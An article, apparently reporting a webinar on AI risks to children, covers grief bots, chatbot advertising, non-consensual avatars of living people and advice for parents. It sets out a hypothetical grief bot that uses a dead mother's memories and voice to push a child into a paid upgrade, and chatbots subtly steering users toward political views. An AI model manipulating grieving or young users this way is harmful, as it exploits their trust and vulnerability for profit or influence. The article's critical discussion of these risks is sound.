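Steele also used grief bots to explain how companies could advertise through chatbots. She asked the audience to imagine a child getting a message that offers to play a song their mother used to love if they upgrade to the paid version. She didn't say that any company had done this.

The offer would be far more powerful than an ordinary advert. The detail about the song would come from the mother's memories and messages, which the family had supplied to build the bot. If the offer arrived in the mother's voice, the child might feel that saying no meant rejecting her. The child might also be too young to realise that a company had written the message to make money.

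Companies have an incentive to do such things. Live Science's *AI griefbots could change how we mourn* says that a grief bot people struggle to stop using may be "a business success but a psychological trap". This is Steele's strongest objection to grief bots, because it holds even if the bots turn out to help people grieve. A regulator would not need to wait for research on bereavement before forbidding the bots to sell anything to children.

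She also saw no reason in theory why a chatbot that can subtly steer people towards a product couldn't steer them towards a political belief or worldview. She gave no example, and a company has a more obvious motive to sell subscriptions than to change a child's politics. But political influence would be harder to spot, because parents wouldn't see a purchase on a bank statement.

Steele's last example was a person who wants a relationship with someone who doesn't want one, and who makes a realistic avatar of that person instead. The tools that turn photos, videos and a voice into an avatar of a dead person work equally well on someone who is alive. Some services might restrict what the avatar says and does, but she expected that others wouldn't. The person it copies might never find out. Steele didn't mention schools, but a teenager could presumably do the same to a classmate.

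Manevich and Haber consider a more sympathetic case, in which the family of someone with dementia makes a chatbot that imitates the person before the illness. They knew of no documented attempt, but thought people might already be doing it informally. They still worry about consent, and that relatives may come to prefer the chatbot to the living person. Steele's example is harder to defend because the person has already refused the relationship.

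### Her advice to parents

In the webinar, Steele called SAIFCA's new guide for parents and educators "quite a clear breakdown of the main AI risks to children". She had little advice about what to do at home. When a viewer asked which preventive measures could support children's mental health, apart from talking to them and supervising their AI use, she said she didn't know.

The other panellists gave more practical advice. Clark suggested that parents try the apps themselves and ask their child, with curiosity rather than alarm, to show them how the apps work. Maheux recommended asking what children do with AI, why, when and with whom, not just how long they spend on it.

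Steele accepted that protecting children is parents' job "for the moment", though she doesn't think it should be. The Futurist(Mom) notes call the alternative "safety by design", meaning that developers build in protection before a product reaches children.

The 2026 Common Sense Media survey suggests that parents can do little by themselves. It found that 44% of children had never talked with a parent about using AI safely. Among those who used chatbots, 17% had seen something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, but only a third of this group had told a trusted adult about the latest incident. Even a parent who had read SAIFCA's guide would probably not hear about most of these incidents.
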